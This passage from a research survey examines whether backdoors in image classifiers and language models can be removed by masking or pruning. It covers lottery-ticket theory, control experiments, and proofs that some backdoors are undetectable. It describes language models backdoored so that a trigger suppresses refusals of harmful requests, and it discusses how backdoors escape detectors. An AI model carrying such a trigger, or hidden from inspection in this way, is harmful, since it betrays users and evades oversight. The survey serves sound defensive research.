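The ASR was almost the same with 100 clean images per class as with two, so a shortage of clean images can't explain the failure. The ASR and RDR are nearly equal, which suggests that most of the triggered images that were not assigned the target label were classified correctly. The masks seem to have stopped the attack on some triggered images but not others.

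The same method removed this attack from a ResNet-18, but it failed when λ, the weight that limits excessive deletion, was increased modestly. Dunnett and colleagues omitted λ for the transformer. Even so, the masks reduced clean accuracy by no more than 3.1%, so there may have been room to delete more.

The test may also have masked the wrong units. A position in the embedding can carry several kinds of information, so deleting it may also remove information the network needs. Dunnett and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and suggest masking other parts of the transformer, such as the matrices that determine how information passes between squares. Until someone tries those, the high ASR is better evidence of a weak search than of overlap.

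### Language models

Researchers have done much less work on pruning backdoored language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 such models from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The trigger makes some of them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and makes others answer in a strongly negative tone.

They expected the backdoors to be easier to delete than general ability, because a model learns a backdoor from a narrow set of examples and its general skills from a huge, varied one. To test this, they deleted attention heads (the parts that move information between words), the feed-forward layers that process each word separately, the smallest weights, or random weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 0.25.

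The table shows approximate results after removing half of the relevant units. For sentiment, the paper gives one figure for both kinds of structured pruning (removing whole heads and removing whole layers).

| Backdoor | Units deleted | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | attention heads | 21 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | feed-forward layers | 21 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
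| Refusal suppression | single weights across the model | 21 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Negative sentiment | heads or feed-forward layers | 46 | 26 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Structured pruning left about three quarters of the original MMLU score, which overstates how much ability survived because guessing alone scores 0.25. In the refusal tests, the models kept between 55% and 61% of their MMLU score above guessing, while the backdoor kept between a third and half of its ASR, so pruning weakened the backdoor only a little more than it weakened the models' ability.

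Some of that difference may come from damage to the model rather than removal of the backdoor. An attack counts as successful only if the model carries out the harmful request. A damaged model may fail to do so because it can no longer write useful instructions, even if the trigger still stops it from refusing.

The sentiment backdoors weakened no faster than general ability. They kept about 57% of their ASR, and the models kept about 58% of their MMLU margin over guessing. At 90% sparsity, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24, about the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are at least as widely distributed as general ability. But they don't report how often the pruned models gave negative answers without the trigger. Another language model judged the tone, and it may have rated some of the broken models' output negative with or without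 the trigger.

One result hints that a language model's backdoor can reuse concepts the model already has. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor triggered by phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with an ASR of up to 97%. The backdoor seems to depend on a broader concept of prominent American politicians, which the model also needs for ordinary answers. The reported pruning results combine all kinds of trigger, so they don't show whether this kind is harder to remove.

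Hughes and colleagues used only generic pruning, without learning a mask that protects ordinary ability or using the trigger to choose what to delete. Their results show that crude pruning is a poor way to remove these backdoors, but they don't establish how much the backdoors overlap with the rest of the model.

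## What the existence or absence of a mask can prove

When a mask removes a backdoor and leaves the clean task intact, it is natural to conclude that the backdoor had parameters of its own. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The masked network still classifies clean images correctly, but the trigger no longer works.
2. The remaining weights kept their values, so only the deletions can have caused the change.
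3. The backdoor therefore needed something in the deleted set, and the clean task can do without that set.
4. So the full network used the deleted parameters for the backdoor and the remaining ones for the clean task.

The last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, which are sound. As explained in the section on overlap, a deleted neuron may also have contributed to the clean task, as long as the network could still perform that task without it.

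Deleting weights can also make a network compute something new. Suppose two connections carry the same feature x to a class score, with weights 0.7 and −0.7. These cancel, so x has no effect on the score in the full network. Deleting the second connection leaves 0.7x, so the score now depends on x. If masks can create abilities this way, the search for a mask may have created the clean subnetwork, and the mask would not show how training had arranged the two tasks in the network.

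### Subnetworks of random networks

A mask can give a network abilities it did not have before. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any given smaller network, a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it. Researchers call these subnetworks strong lottery tickets because they work without training, whereas Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets still have to be trained.

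Let F be the smaller network, with l layers and weights of limited size, and let G be a random network with 2l layers. If G is wide enough, then with high probability there is a weight mask m for which

|F(x) − G(x; m ⊙ θ)| ≤ η

for every input x of length at most 1, where η is the error allowed. The mask keeps about as many weights as F has, up to a constant factor.

The width this first proof required was enormous. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced it from the order of d⁵l²/η² to the order of d · log(dl/η), where d is the width of F. For a target with a width of 100, five layers and an error of 0.01, the first formula gives about 2.5 quadrillion and the second about 1,100. (Both leave out constants and minor factors.)

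The improvement comes from adding random weights together instead of looking for a single one with the right value. Suppose the target network has a connection with weight 0.30, and the random network offers these six numbers:

0.83, −0.61, 0.37, −0.22, 0.14, −0.95

The single number closest to 0.30 is 0.37, which is off by 0.07. But 0.37 − 0.22 + 0.14 = 0.29, which is off by only 0.01. The same six numbers can approximate other weights. For a target of −0.45, for example, 0.37 − 0.61 − 0.22 = −0.46. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles that total. So the number of random numbers needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, whereas finding a single close match takes about twice as many draws each time the allowed error halves.

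Each number corresponds to a path through an extra layer in the network, and the mask keeps the paths whose weights add up to the right total. ReLU would set negative signals on these paths to zero, so the proof handles positive and negative inputs separately, using wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). The random network has to be twice as deep because of the extra layers.

A wide enough random network contains, without any training, a subnetwork that closely copies a classifier with no backdoor. The same random network also contains a close copy of the backdoored classifier, since Pensia and colleagues proved that one random network can be pruned to approximate every target network of a given size. If a search can delete any weights, a clean subnetwork could therefore exist however the backdoor is laid out.

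Something similar happens in practice. In *Can We Find Strong Lottery Tickets in Generative Models?*, Yeo, Jang and colleagues (2022) searched for masks in an untrained image-generating network. They scored the generated images by their distance from real ones, so lower is better. With 10% of its 11 million random weights kept, the network scored 15.06 on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.86 for a trained network of the same design. On photographs of bedrooms, the masked network did slightly worse than the trained one, scoring 20.21 compared with 17.32.

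The theorems do not cover a backdoored ResNet-18, because its weights are trained rather than random and the proofs guarantee only subnetworks of about half its depth. The early proofs also assumed that neurons have no biases. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (Fischer, Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2021) showed that a ReLU network without biases can't even output the constant 0.5, because it always maps a zero input to zero, and extended the theorem to networks with biases. The theorems show that finding a clean subnetwork is not enough to establish that the backdoor had its own parameters, but they don't prove that every backdoored network contains a clean subnetwork.

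### Unbiased parts of biased networks

A network trained mostly on photographs of foxes in deserts and cats in houses may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues reported in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021) that networks biased in this way still contain unbiased subnetworks.

The parallel with backdoors is close, since in both cases the network learned a shortcut alongside the intended task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, point out that Zhang and colleagues' search needs enough examples in which the shortcut fails, such as a cat in a desert. They explain why with a simple classifier that has one reliable feature and D misleading ones. Each misleading feature agrees with the correct label with probability p. Their upper limit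 on the masked classifier's error falls as this quantity rises:

k₀ + (2p − 1) · (α₁k₁ + ... + α_D k_D)

Here k₀ is the probability that the mask keeps the reliable feature's weight, k₁ to k_D are the probabilities for the misleading ones, and each α is the size of a misleading weight relative to the reliable one. If p = 0.9, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.8, so keeping the misleading weights appears to help. On unbiased data, p is 0.5 and the factor is zero. Adding counterexamples until they make up about 44% of the data has the same effect. (The result compares upper limits, so it doesn't strictly prove that a search on biased data will keep the wrong weights.)

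For a backdoor, the counterexample would be a correctly labeled image with the trigger on it. A defender can't make such images without having the trigger, which helps explain why Wu and Wang's mask trained only for clean accuracy left the backdoor in place.

Zhang and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that a trained network can contain both a shortcut and a sound method. But their evidence is also a mask, so it has the same weakness. With enough counterexamples, a search for a mask might assemble an unbiased classifier that the full network was not using.

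### Why a small neuron mask is better evidence

The backdoor masks researchers have found are usually much more limited than the ones in the theorems. Li, Jiang and Yi's masks delete 30 filters from a ResNet-18. By Wu and Wang's count of 4,810 neurons, there are about 10^78 ways to choose 30. That is too few for selection alone to produce a good classifier. If every mask gave a network that guessed at random among ten classes, the best would probably get no more than about 16% of 10,000 test images right. The real masked networks have clean accuracy above 90%, which must therefore come almost entirely from what training put in the remaining weights. This argument fails for unrestricted weight masks, because 11 million weights allow about 10^3,300,000 masks.

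Masking whole neurons also limits what a search can create. Malach and colleagues proved that in a random network with one hidden layer, masking neurons can achieve only about as much as training the output weights and leaving the hidden layer random. Earlier work showed that this kind of training can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. But the restriction is weaker in other designs. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) extends the strong lottery ticket results to structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights, in sufficiently large convolutional networks.

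What a mask can prove also depends on how much data the search used. Yeo and colleagues' search used real images and a separate trained image classifier. Chai and Chen's search used ten labelled images, yet the masked network classified 76.46% of clean test images correctly. Ten images contain far too little information to train such a classifier from scratch, so most of its ability must already have been in the original network, even though the search could adjust millions of weights.

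All three considerations make it unlikely that the search created the ability to do the clean task. They don't show that the deleted neurons were used only for the backdoor, because the network may also have used them for the clean task without needing them.

### Control experiments

Random masks are the simplest check on whether the choice of neurons mattered. The researcher repeatedly deletes random neurons, as many from each layer as the learned mask deleted, and measures ASR and clean accuracy each time. If the random masks do as well as the learned one, the backdoor was merely fragile. In Wu and Wang's digit classifier, a mask that deleted two of 48 convolutional neurons removed the backdoor. A random pair has a 1 in 1,128 chance of being the same two neurons, so if many random pairs also worked, the backdoor could not be confined to those two. Yeo and colleagues made this comparison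 for their image generator, and random pruning didn't produce realistic images.

Running the same search on a network trained without poisoned data shows how many neurons it deletes when there is no backdoor. Suppose it deletes 240 neurons from a backdoored network and 190 from its clean counterpart. Then most of the 240 deletions probably result from how the search works, and perhaps 50 are due to the backdoor. The search can also be run on an untrained network. If it can extract an accurate classifier from random weights, its success on a backdoored network is weak evidence about what training did.

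Researchers can also put the deleted neurons back one at a time. If restoring a neuron brings the backdoor back, deleting it was necessary given the other deletions, while a neuron that changes nothing when restored may have been idle. In DFBA, the attacker writes the backdoor along a known path of neurons, so researchers can check more directly by comparing the mask with that path.

### When a search finds nothing

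A failed search is weak evidence that no mask exists, since it can try only a tiny fraction of ResNet-18's 2^4810 neuron masks.

Better algorithms can help, but Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best weight mask in every case, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Such an algorithm could be used to train small networks optimally, which is known to be intractable in general. Good masks can therefore exist where no feasible search will find them, although this is a worst-case result and a typical backdoor may be much easier to remove.

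Failing to find an unbiased subnetwork doesn't prove that none exists. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) applies Zhang and colleagues' method to images made of two parts, where the misleading part predicts the label perfectly in training. The subnetworks it found did no better than chance once the misleading part was randomised. The paper concludes that no unbiased subnetwork existed because the network had learned to ignore the other part completely. But a network can ignore a feature because its weights cancel, as in the example with 0.7 and −0.7, and a mask can undo the cancellation. The result is also less relevant to most backdoors, because the trigger appears on only a small share of the training images and the network has to learn ordinary features to classify the others.

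A proof that no mask exists must cover every possible mask. This is possible if each triggered image produces exactly the same activity at some layer as a clean image of the target class, the matches are spread evenly over that class, and only later layers can be masked. Any mask must then give both images the same label. Lowering the ASR to 5% would mean misclassifying 95% of the target class, which would reduce clean accuracy by about nine points in a ten-class network that started at 94%. Network 3 from the section on definitions fails for this reason. In a large network, the activity is unlikely to match exactly, so a proof would also need to bound how much later layers could amplify the differences.

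### A claimed proof of inseparability

*Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that some backdoors can't be pruned without hurting performance on the clean task. The attacker distributes a small add-on for a vision transformer and leaves the transformer itself unchanged. The add-on reads the transformer's internal features and inserts extra ones, which improve accuracy on clean images and produce the target label on triggered images.

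The argument makes four assumptions: the add-on is small, clean and triggered images have overlapping features, training favours small parameter values, and a single combined loss trains both tasks. It then replaces the add-on with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one:

L(φ) = ‖Cφ − Y‖² + λ‖φ‖²

Here φ lists the parameters, C describes how the outputs for clean and triggered examples depend on them, Y holds the desired outputs, and λ penalises large parameters. Liu and colleagues state in their "functional inseparability" corollary that if the clean and backdoor tasks share a direction in parameter space, deleting the largest parameters increases the loss on both.

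Their calculation supports only a weaker claim. It shows that the combined loss rises, as it must when any parameters move away from the unique minimum. But the combined loss can rise because of the attack alone. Take an add-on with two parameters, a and b, where the clean task needs a = 1 and the attack needs a = 1 and b = 2:

clean loss = (a − 1)², attack loss = (a − 1)² + (b − 2)²

The tasks share the direction a, so the corollary's condition holds. Without the penalty, the best values are a = 1 and b = 2.

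| Deleted | Clean loss | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 4 |

The larger parameter is b, and deleting it destroys the attack without affecting the clean task. Including the penalty shrinks both values, but deleting b still leaves the clean loss unchanged. The corollary is therefore false as stated. When deleting a set of parameters harms both tasks, as deleting a does here, that rules out only one mask. Ruling out all masks would require showing that each one either leaves the ASR above the ceiling τ or reduces clean accuracy by more than ε.

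The experiments have a similar gap. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that 94.49% of the add-on's weights were close to zero. They divided the rest into a "core" of the largest weights and a "periphery", and tested each part alone.

| Add-on | Share of its weights kept (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 86.16 | 0.00 |
| complete | 100 | 91.44 | 100.00 |
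| core only | 0.27 | 91.10 | 100.00 |
| periphery only | 5.24 | 86.40 | 1.52 |

The core carries both the attack and the gain in accuracy. But the last row shows the result of a mask that removes nearly all of the backdoor and lowers accuracy by 5.04 points. That drop exceeds a four-point limit, but the network is still slightly more accurate than the original transformer. The core also contains roughly 6,000 weights, and deleting all of them can't show whether the attack and the accuracy gain depend on the same ones. A search within the core might find a smaller set that matters only to the attack.

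Liu and colleagues also trained the add-on for one pass on triggered images with random labels. The ASR fell from 100% to zero and clean accuracy fell to 2.52%, which they take as proof that the functions are inseparable. But the trigger is almost invisible, so they were training on nearly ordinary images with wrong labels, which would damage accuracy wherever the backdoor was. The attack also survived when they pruned 90% of the add-on's weights. This is unsurprising if they pruned the smallest weights first, since more than 90% were already close to zero.

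### Undetectable is not unremovable

A proof that detecting backdoors is infeasible does not settle whether they can be removed. Removing a backdoor means producing a network in which the trigger no longer works, which is a different task from deciding whether a network has a backdoor.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues published the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes two of their constructions. One hides a backdoor from anyone who can only query the network. The other hides it even from someone who can read every weight, but works only for simple networks with one layer of random weights.

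Choudhary and colleagues extend the second result to trained multilayer image classifiers. Their clean reference is the original network with a little random noise added to some weights. Telling the backdoored network apart from this reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the statistical problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in the relevant range.

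In the experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. On average, the share of backdoored networks they flagged was 0.12 higher than the share of clean networks they flagged, where a perfect detector would have a difference of 1. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of very wide layers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 86.8% for the reference networks and 78.3% for the backdoored ones, so someone who knew the original accuracy could often tell them apart by testing them.

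It was sometimes possible to remove the backdoor without detecting it. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of a ResNet-18 on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two other architectures on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of at least 99%. A defender could also discard the final layers, which are the only ones this attack changes, and train new ones on clean data without learning whether the old ones had a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on methods that don't depend on detection, which Goldwasser and others explored theoretically in 2024.

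Undetectability limits what a defender can learn from a mask. If an efficient search typically deleted more neurons from backdoored networks than from clean ones, or reduced their accuracy more, a defender could use that difference to detect the backdoor. So if the backdoor is undetectable, the search must behave almost identically on both. It could still remove the backdoor, but it would make the same kind of deletions in a clean network, so a defender who ran it on a clean network as a control would see no difference.
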